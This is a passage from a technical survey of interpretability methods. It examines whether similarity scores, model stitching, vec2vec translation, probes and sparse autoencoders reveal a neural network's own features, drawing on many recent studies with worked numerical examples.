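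Bangachev and colleagues offer a reason why neighbours might match when distances don't. Suppose each object has a small set of attributes, and a network represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute. If the directions overlap little and there is little noise, an object's nearest neighbours are those that share the most attributes with it. Two networks that represent the same attributes then have similar neighbours, even if they give the attributes different weights and directions. As evidence, they report that neighbour overlap is usually higher for features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than for the activations themselves, especially between vision and language models.

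### Untrained networks with high scores

Networks can score highly without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using the activations at the last token of each problem. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights. Neighbour overlap with k = 5 was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592). The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture and that training makes the models less similar.

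The untrained models may agree because a random layer tends to keep similar inputs similar, so two random networks can both reflect similarities already present in the problems. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't reveal this, because it breaks the pairing between inputs that this agreement depends on. Measuring what training contributed therefore requires untrained networks as a second baseline. This effect is probably smaller when one network processes pictures and the other processes captions, because raw pixels and words have less structure in common.

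The claim that training drives models apart is less certain, because the result depends on which layers are compared. The same paper reports an average CKA of 0.875 for trained models in the layers before a probe can detect whether the model will answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. In the earlier layers, trained models are therefore about as similar as untrained models are on average. The scores are also uncalibrated. Another baseline, a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, looks doubtful. The paper attributes it to the models' different vocabularies, but by the formula above, even unrelated activations for 800 inputs should average at least 0.001. Perhaps every problem ended with the same token, so the embeddings did not vary and there was nothing to compare.

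Pairs of models had a higher average CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on problems where they agreed (0.906). CKA was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), although mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern. A high score between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they reason in the same way.

### Identical content with low scores

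A low score is also hard to interpret, because two networks can learn the same thing in different geometries. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. The second matrix can undo any invertible change to the compressed activations, so the task does not determine the distances between them. Under ordinary gradient descent, these distances depend on the random starting weights, however much data the network is trained on. The researchers set strict limits on how far two training runs could differ in CKA, distances and neighbours. None of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size met any of the limits. With weight decay, pairs reliably met them from 4,096 examples onwards.

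Liu and colleagues analyse what happens when networks use superposition. In their model, both networks have the same n features, z, but encode them along different directions, so that y = Az in one network and y = Bz in the other. In the first network, the dot product between two inputs i and j is

yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀ (AᵀA) zⱼ

The matrix AᵀA, which they call a Gram matrix, contains the dot product of every feature's direction with every other's. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their values average out over many inputs, and the score becomes

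CKA ≈ Tr(AᵀA BᵀB) / √(Tr((AᵀA)²) × Tr((BᵀB)²))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The features themselves no longer appear in the formula. CKA compares how the directions overlap in one network with how they overlap in the other. If every feature had its own perpendicular direction of equal length, the two Gram matrices would be proportional and the score would be 1.

Suppose that each network encodes 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, along directions drawn independently from a bell curve. Each Gram matrix then has 1,000 diagonal entries of about 100, which match between the networks. It also has 999,000 other entries with a typical size of about 10, which are positive or negative at random and don't match. The squares of the diagonal entries add up to about 10 million and the squares of the others to about 100 million. The networks therefore agree on about one eleventh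 of the total. More exactly, the expected score is close to

m / (m + n + 1) = 100 / 1,101 ≈ 0.09

where m is the number of dimensions. So two networks with exactly the same 1,000 features have a CKA of 0.09. CKA's indifference to rotation doesn't help, because two random sets of overlapping directions are generally not rotated copies of each other. Nor does fitting a linear map from one network's activations to the other's, which on average explains only m/n, or 10 percent, of the variance. If the features are sparse enough, both networks still hold all of their values in recoverable form.

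Liu and colleagues also show that the scores can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order, which they call rank inversion. In their simulations, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them but had fewer dimensions. Suppose two networks each encode 1,000 features in 200 dimensions but share only 700 of those features. By the same calculation, their expected CKA is about 0.7 × 200/1,201, or 0.12, compared with 0.09 for the pair with identical features in 100 dimensions.

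Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may score higher because they compress their features less. Calibrating the scores by shuffling the inputs doesn't correct for this, because it removes similarity that arises by chance but doesn't restore similarity that compression hides. If calibrated scores still rise with model size, the cause could therefore be wider layers rather than more shared features. But larger models probably also represent more features, and if the number of features grows as fast as the width, compression stays the same.

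Independent random directions are close to a worst case. Roeder and colleagues' theorem, for example, rules them out in the last layers of networks with identical outputs and the same width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that networks with similar training may learn similar directions. They also acknowledge that real features are correlated, a case their formulas do not cover.

### How far sparse autoencoders restore the match

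If superposition hides shared features, recovering those features should raise the similarity score. Liu and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. They first trained networks to compress the features and a matching decoder to recover them, using the true features as the target. As long as the networks had enough dimensions for recovery, a linear map from one network's recovered features predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly.

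They then trained SAEs on the activations alone, as an investigator of a real network would have to. The features from two networks matched much better than the raw activations did, and almost as well as the known features did. But the researchers had told each SAE how many features there were and how many to keep active, which nobody knows for a real network. They also measured the match by how well a linear map predicts one set of features from the other. This score can be perfect even if each SAE has mixed the true features together, provided the mixing is linear and reversible. The result is therefore good evidence that the SAEs recovered shared information, but weaker evidence that they recovered the individual features.

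The final test used two families of trained vision networks, DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of layers, SAE features from one network predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. However, Liu and colleagues trained the SAEs for each pair jointly and required the features from each network to reconstruct the activations of both. The SAEs were therefore trained on the task they were tested on, although the test used new images. They also had a nonlinear step and twice as many features as there were activations, while the prediction from raw activations used only a linear map. The result is consistent with superposition, but SAEs trained this way might improve the match even between networks without superposition.

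A low score between raw activations therefore doesn't refute the convergence claim. A high score doesn't support the readout claim either, because one number for a whole layer doesn't show where any concept is. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that a high score doesn't settle what the activations represent. They draw on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about mental states. If a state occurs in response to dogs and also to horses in poor light, the correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents only dogs or also some horses. Two networks could have the same state and make the same mistakes, and their similarity score would be perfect under either interpretation. Landau and Keren think answering this requires studying how the rest of the network uses the state.

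### Stitching networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher joins the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B with a small new layer, and trains only that layer. If the combined network performs nearly as well as the originals, A's activations contain what B's late layers need, in a form that the joining layer can convert. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used this test in 2021 to compare networks trained in different ways. According to *Convergence Without Understanding*, stitching works at early and middle layers but fails at late ones.

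Stitching has an advantage over CKA because it can ignore differences that don't affect performance. In the example with four days, a joining layer could halve one activation and double the other, and the two networks would match perfectly. Stitching also gives information about encoding, which neither the natural latents theorem nor a low CKA does. If a linear joining layer is enough, A has not scrambled the information B uses the way the random permutation scrambled Bob's byte.

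But a successful stitch is ambiguous, for two reasons. Training the joining layer on the final task rewards any activations that make B give the right answer, even if B would never produce them itself. A powerful enough joining layer could also compute much of what A was supposed to have computed. A failed stitch is ambiguous too. In the case with 1,000 shared features and random directions, the features are identical, but a linear joining layer can carry across only about a tenth of the variance.

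Stitching is most useful for reading a network if somebody already understands the other one. Suppose the joining layer multiplies A's activations by a matrix S and closely reproduces B's activations. If the weights w recover the temperature from B, then the weights Sᵀw recover it from A. In the earlier example with two activations, B was a copy of A with its first activation doubled, so B's readout weights of (0.5, 2) become (1, 2), the correct weights for A. If nobody can read B, S provides no starting point for reading A.

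### Translation without paired examples

Fitting a map such as S normally requires running both networks on the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Jha and colleagues, introduced vec2vec, which removes this requirement for text embeddings, the vectors that search engines and similar systems use to represent whole passages. The method starts with a collection of vectors from each of two models, with no text known to appear in both collections. It then learns translators in both directions through a shared intermediate space. The translators are trained to produce vectors that resemble the target model's own, to recover the original vector when translating back, and to preserve the similarities between vectors.

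The translated vectors were close to the ones the target model produces for the same text. This is stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score, because the method had to find the correspondence as well as measure it. The method works only if the data has a distinctive shape. If the vectors followed the same bell curve in every direction, their distribution would look the same after any rotation, and no method could find the right rotation without paired examples.

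Vec2vec comes closest of all the convergence tests to producing a readout. Jha and colleagues showed that someone who has only the vectors from an unfamiliar model can translate them into the space of a familiar one and infer facts about the original documents. Here convergence helps a reader who starts with no labels for the unfamiliar model, provided that readout methods already exist for the familiar one. Embedding models are also a favourable case, because their training usually places passages with similar meanings close together. The result doesn't show that the method would work on a middle layer of a language model, where activations also have to support the model's later computation.

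### Carrying probes and steering directions across

The most direct test is to take something that works in one network and try it in another. *Convergence Without Understanding* did this with a correctness probe, which was 66 percent accurate on other models. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9 percent accurate, so the improvement was small, though the probe beat this baseline in 78 of 91 pairs of models. The probe might also be detecting how difficult a question is. Difficulty is roughly the same for every model, so a probe for it would transfer even if the models had no common representation of being right.

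Steering directions can test whether a network uses information as well as whether it contains it. If adding v to A's activations strengthens a concept, and S maps A's activations to B's, then adding Sv to B's activations should strengthen the same concept in B. *Convergence Without Understanding* cites Huang and others (2025), who used linear maps to transfer changes in behaviour between language models in this way. A successful transfer shows that B's later layers respond to the translated direction, but not that B normally uses it, because a large enough push along any of many directions can change what a network does.

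In both kinds of transfer, the reader's interpretation comes from the first network. If researchers have labelled a direction "correctness" when it actually tracks the difficulty of the question, an accurate map will carry both the direction and the wrong label to the second network. A successful transfer confirms only that the two directions correspond, but it can be mistaken for independent evidence that the label is right.

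## Whether sparse autoencoders find a network's own features

Transferring a direction from one network to another is useful only if someone has already found it in the first. Researchers without labels or a readable second network usually start with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as MacMillan and Ouellette did when they found GraphCast's cyclone feature. But an SAE produces a dictionary of directions for any activations it is trained on, so getting a dictionary isn't evidence that the network uses those directions.

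### How a sparse autoencoder works

If h is the vector of activations at one layer, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a longer list z, whose entries are the SAE's latents. Most of them are zero on any one input. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimize

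‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on active latents. Training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the latents and lengthening their directions, so researchers fix every direction's length at 1. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

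Because the encoder is a single step, it can give the latents the wrong values even when the decoder has the right directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example of cyclones, dust storms and blizzards, the activations for a cyclone with a dust storm and those for a cyclone with a blizzard add up to the activations for a cyclone alone. This means an encoder of this form can't give the cyclone latent a value of 1 in all three cases and 0 in calm weather.

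The latents an SAE learns depend on the layer and text the analyst chooses, the number of latents, and how many may be active at once. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs that generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests when trained on ordinary web text, but did when trained on chat conversations. The analyst also chooses the SAE's form, in which each latent is one non-negative number multiplying one direction. Using it means assuming that the network's features have that form too.

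SAEs never reconstruct a network's activations exactly. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

If a network has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine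 similarity between their directions (1 means identical directions). A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoder and the decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the others. Some unmatched latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so a researcher who had trained just that second SAE would have missed it.

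Other studies found more agreement. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared two small SAEs on GPT-2 as a control for their main experiments. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each latent's chance of reappearing in another run.

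| Study | Network | Latents | Latents with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% on average |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | 3,072 | 94% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since the last two studies compared only decoder directions. But the pattern fits what Paulo and Belrose found when they varied one setting at a time. Agreement fell as they added latents or let more of them be active, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs trained with a penalty than for those using the TopK rule.

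A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce in hundreds of dimensions, but it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. At that angle, only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Two latents can therefore count as the same and still respond differently to many inputs.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that about 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, while about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. They then removed latents of each kind from the reconstruction, taking four unstable ones for every stable one because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

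The directions of the unstable latents varied between runs, but they tended to fall in the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues think many of these latents form different bases for one shared subspace. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. This shows that a shared subspace can make latents unstable, though the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2. By their measure, the region in GPT-2 has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, so knowing the region narrows the search for a latent's direction only modestly.

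### Raising agreement between runs

Researchers have several ways to make SAEs more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and had more stable latents. Others have tied the SAE's directions to typical data points, trained the SAE on text the model produced, or required the early part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest.

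Some of this agreement comes from the training procedure. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Brzozowski and Chung of SAEs whose directions are tied to data points. Tying them did not make runs more likely to converge on the same directions when the runs started independently. These SAEs had seemed unusually stable, but every run had started from the same initial directions.

An analyst can also change the amount of agreement between runs without changing the network. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues raised the share of stable latents from 52 to 81 percent by replacing the TopK rule with a penalty at about the same sparsity, while the share of variance that the SAE explained fell from 89 to 83 percent. The network's features can't have become more real as a result. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same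 directions every time, up to sign, but few people would consider them a network's concepts. Agreement between runs therefore rules out only one source of error, the random start, though disagreement is good evidence that at least one dictionary doesn't contain the network's own list of features.

### Larger dictionaries

An SAE with more latents might just add features that a smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They moved latents one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information that the smaller SAE already had.

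Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE reconstructed activations noticeably worse when that latent was active. But many latents in larger SAEs were narrower versions or combinations of latents in smaller ones.

The sparsity penalty can favour latents that represent combinations of properties. Suppose a network represents colour and shape along perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with separate latents for "blue" and "square" needs both latents at a value of 1 to reconstruct a blue square, for a total penalty of 2. A spare latent for the combination can point halfway between the two directions and reconstruct the same activations with a single value of √2, or about 1.4. This lowers the penalty even if colour and shape are independent. With three colours and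 three shapes, a large SAE could learn nine combinations instead of the six properties.

To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and a few other things. These parts resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

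This is good evidence that the large SAE's latents can be divided into parts. It is weaker evidence that the parts are the network's own units, because the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions and has the same bias towards sparse descriptions as the first. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis examines the SAE's weights and does not test whether GPT-2 computes with the parts.

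Makelov and others (2025) give a simpler case, where the data came from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the SAE's objective than the best dictionary with two latents. When a latent splits in a larger SAE, the split may therefore reflect the objective rather than a finer distinction in the network.

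### Absorption

Another failure occurs when one concept is a special case of another. Suppose that a weather network has perpendicular directions for "storm" and "cyclone", and that every cyclone is also a storm. If 4 percent of inputs contain an ordinary storm and 1 percent contain a cyclone, separate latents for the two concepts have an average penalty of

0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.060

The SAE can lower the penalty by including the storm direction in the cyclone latent's direction and keeping the storm latent at zero during cyclones. The penalty for a cyclone then falls from 2 to √2, and the average penalty falls to about 0.054. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. Researchers call this absorption because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

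A latent that has lost part of its concept this way is hard to detect from the inputs that activate it. Every one of those inputs contains a storm, so the label "storm" looks right, but someone who used the latent to watch for storms would miss every cyclone.

Chanin and others found an example of absorption in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent responded to words beginning with S and mostly agreed with a probe for that property, but it was inactive on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word carried the information instead. Removing that second latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. Across many SAEs, their measure of absorption averaged up to about 0.35 and rose with width and sparsity. They measured it only for first letters, using thresholds set by hand, so the rate for other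 concepts could be quite different.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations separately, so a specific latent outside the smallest part can't substitute for a general latent inside it. On the first-letter test, this lowered absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, but the SAE explained two percentage points less of the variance. The designer imposes the nesting, so a hierarchy in the result isn't evidence that the network has one.

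### Features from untrained networks

SAEs can also produce convincing latents when the network has learned nothing, as they did in the GraphCast model with random weights. Heap and others (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and got plausible automatic descriptions of the latents. For example, a latent can respond to one particular word because that word always enters the network as the same vector.

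Gerasimov and colleagues compared a trained GPT-2 with a random one. Latents from the random network could still have descriptions that predicted their activity well, but very few of those latents reappeared between runs. In this case, at least, checking stability across seeds revealed a problem that was not apparent from the descriptions.

Korznikov and others (2026) used a trained network but kept the SAE's directions close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how well descriptions predict the latents' activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score on that measure is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions. Some tests do separate the two kinds of SAE. Makelov and others tried to change GPT-2's behaviour on a grammatical task by editing only two latents, and directions frozen at random values did markedly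 worse than trained ones.

### Controlling false discoveries

A search through thousands of latents for one that correlates with sentiment will turn up some by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no extra information about the labels. A classifier then receives both the originals and the copies:

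1. Subtract the size of the copy's weight in the classifier from the size of the original's weight.
2. Choose a threshold, and count the latents whose difference is above it.
3. Count the latents whose difference is equally far below zero. Since an irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, this number estimates how many of the selected latents are false discoveries.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false discoveries is within the target.

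Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M and tested them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents, with a target of keeping the expected share of false discoveries to at most 10 percent. The share in any one experiment may be higher. The guarantee also depends on realistic copies of the latents, and Enkhbayar's copies follow a bell curve, which poorly describes latents that are usually zero.

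The test doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the other 75 percent of latents represent noise or spurious correlations. A latent for French text wouldn't predict whether a review is positive, so it would fail the test even if the network relied on it constantly. The test can also reject a latent that does track sentiment if other latents already supply the same information, which is likely when an SAE has split one feature into several. A selected latent need only be associated with the labels. Knockoffs make claims about that association more trustworthy, but they don't show whether the latent is one of the network's own units.

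### What the recovery theorems require

Chen and others (2025) prove that one SAE variant finds the true features when activations arise from a particular statistical model. Cui and others (2025) work out the best possible SAE in the cases they analyse, and find that it recovers the true features only if these are extremely sparse. Tang and others (2026) show that the objectives of SAEs and related methods can have several solutions, including ones with absorption.

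The storm example shows why such conditions are necessary. The correct dictionary reconstructed everything perfectly but had a higher penalty than the incorrect one, so better training or more data would only have made the SAE learn the incorrect dictionary more reliably. A theorem has to exclude cases like this by restricting how features occur together, how many there are or how the SAE works. Nobody can check most of these restrictions directly, because a trained network's features aren't known in advance. Shi and colleagues conclude that applying a theorem to a real network requires either evidence that its assumptions hold or a further proof that the theorem still holds when they fail.

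An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when the features violate its assumptions, so good reconstruction doesn't show that it has found the network's own features. Suppose a network represents wind direction as a point on a circle, with all directions equally common. An SAE with eight latents spaced 45 degrees apart, only one of them active at a time, explains about 95 percent of the variance. With 16 latents it explains nearly 99 percent. A researcher would find a latent for northerly wind, another for north-easterly wind and so on, all with accurate labels, and might never notice that the network has a single continuous variable. Another run could learn the same eight latents turned by 20 degrees and reconstruct the circle equally well, and every latent would pass the 0.7 test for a match.

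Bhalla and others (2026) similarly report that, in Llama-3.1-8B, five kinds of SAE used far more latents for curved features than the features had dimensions.

Training an SAE to reconstruct activations also rewards it for capturing whatever varies most, which may not be what the network uses. In one network, Braun and others (2024) found that an ordinary SAE had 593 latents near a single direction, even though changing the activations along that direction after the first token had almost no effect on the output. An SAE they trained partly to preserve the network's output had two latents near that direction.

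Gurnee and others (2026) found the reverse, a small component with a large effect. They derived directions for individual words from how sensitive a model's output was to its activations, without using an autoencoder. The best 16 of these directions captured only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a typical concept's activation vector. When the researchers swapped the part of the vector captured by those directions for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest of the vector. The work used private models, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication, but it suggests that an SAE could explain most of the variance and still miss what matters for behaviour.

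### One dictionary for several models

If different networks learn the same features, researchers can use that fact to extract them. A crosscoder is an SAE that covers several layers or several models with one set of latents. For two models, it uses a single list z for each input and a separate decoder for each model:

h_A ≈ D_A z + c_A

h_B ≈ D_B z + c_B

Each latent has one direction in model A and another in model B. The latent is shared if both directions are long, and belongs to a single model if one is close to zero. Interpreting a shared latent gives a label that applies to both networks, while latents that belong to one model may show what changed when a developer trained it further.

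A crosscoder computes z from both models' activations together, while a universal SAE computes z from one model's activations and must use it to reconstruct the activations of all the models. Learning a latent that only one model supports therefore increases the universal SAE's reconstruction error. Liu and colleagues trained their SAEs for pairs of vision networks in much the same way.

Combining networks can make features easier to extract when the networks share those features but represent them in different directions. In each of the earlier networks, with 1,000 shared features in 100 dimensions, two features typically overlap by about 0.1. Concatenating the two networks' activations gives 200 dimensions for the same features, and the typical overlap falls to about 0.07. Features that overlap by chance in one network are unlikely to overlap the same way in the other, so the combined activations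 separate them better.

### Found in both models, therefore real?

A latent found in two models can still be an artefact. Finding it twice helps rule out errors that are independent between the models, such as accidental overlaps or an unlucky random start, but many of an SAE's errors are not independent.

Absorption, for example, depends on how often storms and cyclones occur together and on the form of the penalty. If both networks have perpendicular directions for the two concepts and process the same weather data, SAEs trained on each will tend to learn the same storm latent, one that is inactive during cyclones. These latents would match very closely even though both would misrepresent their network's storm feature.

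Shared data can even make two different concepts look like one. If dust storms and high winds always occur together, as in the earlier example, model A might represent only the dust storms and model B only the winds. A single crosscoder latent can reconstruct both by pointing along A's dust direction and B's wind direction. With a TopK rule, this uses one of the k permitted latents instead of two. The latent would look like a shared concept, although neither model represents the other's concept.

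Features from two SAEs can also match because the SAEs started from the same weights. Balagansky and others matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this.

Failing to find a latent in both models is also weak evidence that the models differ. Shi and colleagues recount that researchers traced some latents that seemed to belong to one model back to the crosscoder's objective, although they didn't estimate how many. If only 42 percent of latents match between two SAEs trained separately on the same network, a 42 percent match between SAEs trained on different networks isn't evidence that the networks differ. Any comparison of models therefore needs a baseline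 that compares SAEs trained with different seeds on one model.

A match means more if the two networks learned from different data, if it is absent when one of them has random weights, and if changing the latent has the same specific effect in both. The last test is important because a latent can have the correct direction and still not work. In a small artificial setting, Bal (2026) examined 22 features whose SAE directions were nearly right (similarity above 0.90). In a well-trained SAE, 2 of their latents were never active when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, as many as 17 were never active when the feature was present.

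### Decomposing weights

All of these methods describe activations. Sharkey and colleagues object that activations are only the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms, while the mechanisms themselves are in the weights. A dictionary of activations also depends on the text used to produce them, which is a drawback if the dictionary is meant to reveal the network's basic units.

Transcoders partly describe mechanisms. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it reconstructs the output of one part of the network from that part's input, so it approximates a computation. The errors in this approximation remain unexplained. In a model with 18 layers, researchers at Anthropic replaced the feedforward layers with a version of the transcoder with 10 million latents. They found that 39 percent of the influence on the output, measured along weighted paths, still ran through the reconstruction errors.

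Weight decomposition splits the weights directly. It writes them as a sum of components and searches for components of which any single input needs only a few. Suppose a layer doubles the temperature and triples the humidity. Its weights are the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). One way to split it is

(2, 0; 0, 3) = (2, 0; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 0, 3)

where a semicolon separates the rows. When only the temperature is present, the first component gives the right output alone. Another way is

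(2, 0; 0, 3) = (1, 1; 1, 1) + (1, −1; −1, 2)

This sum is equally correct, but every input needs both components, so the method would reject it.

An advantage of weight decomposition over SAEs is that its components have to add up to weights that anyone can inspect. But the choice of split still depends on the inputs, so features that always occur together remain a problem. If temperature and humidity always changed together, every input would need both components of the first split, and that split would lose its advantage. Researchers have tried weight decomposition only on smaller networks than those they study with SAEs, according to Shi and colleagues, so there is less evidence about whether its components are unique or readable in a large model.

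## Probes and learned maps, and when they add the concept themselves

An analyst who uses an SAE or a weight decomposition has to work out afterwards what each part means. An analyst who already has a concept in mind can start from labelled examples of it, or from a guess about how the network computes its answers. The analyst then names the result in advance, but the tool may have learned to compute the concept during its own training instead of finding it in the network.

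### Weak probes and strong probes

The simplest tool of this kind is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no concept, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples of the concept and close to 0 for everything else. The analyst then tests the probe on new examples.

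A linear probe can pick up a neighbouring concept along with the intended one. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, used artificial images of coloured shapes and varied how often red and triangles appeared together. When they appeared together more often, the directions for the two concepts were more alike, and a standard test of a concept's influence gave red a higher score for the class of striped triangles.

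Deciding how powerful the probe should be is harder. Suppose a weather network has one activation that is 1 when the temperature is rising and −1 when it is falling, and a second activation that does the same for pressure. We want to know whether the network also has the concept of temperature and pressure moving in the same direction. The concept applies to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but not to (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the first two points from the others, so a linear probe always gets at least one of the four wrong. A probe that can multiply the two activations gets all four right, but the probe is doing the multiplying. The network may never combine the two activations, and its forecasts may not depend on whether they have the same sign.

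In other networks, a stronger probe would be the right choice. In the earlier example of two rare features packed into one activation, the network has encoded both features, but a linear probe reads them badly. Here, as in the previous case, the linear probe does poorly and the stronger probe does well, so the scores alone can't show whether the network or the probe formed the concept.

### Control tasks and usable information

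*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. One of the tasks was to read parts of speech from a language model's activations. For the matching control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The labels are random, so the model can't have learned them, and a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

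Suppose a large probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on the control task, while a linear probe scores 96 and 70 percent. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. The large probe's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. They also found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective.

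Control tasks detect memorization, but a probe can also add a concept in other ways. A probe that multiplies two activations can't memorize thousands of arbitrary labels, so it would look highly selective. In the weather example, though, the comparison of temperature with pressure would still happen entirely in the probe.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, made the reader's limits part of the definition of information. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader is able to use. The usable information that X holds about Y is

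I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, left by the best predictor in V without access to X. H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty left by the best predictor in V with access to X. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information.

In the weather example, suppose the four combinations are equally common. Temperature and pressure then move together half the time, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than predict a probability of 0.5 in every case, which leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit, so the usable information is zero. For a reader who can multiply activations, the usable information is 1 bit.

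Processing can increase usable information, even though it can't increase ordinary information. If the network's next layer multiplies the two activations and stores the result, the information usable by a linear probe rises from 0 to 1 bit. This fits the intuition that the network has now formed the concept. Usable information can therefore differ between a plain encoding and a shuffled one, while the entropies in the natural latents theorem are the same for both. But someone still has to choose V, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

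Other researchers have proposed reporting a probe's accuracy at each level of complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the probing literature never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity.

### Changing the variable and checking the output

Even a well-chosen probe shows only that activations contain information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the supposed variable and check the output. A common version is the interchange intervention:

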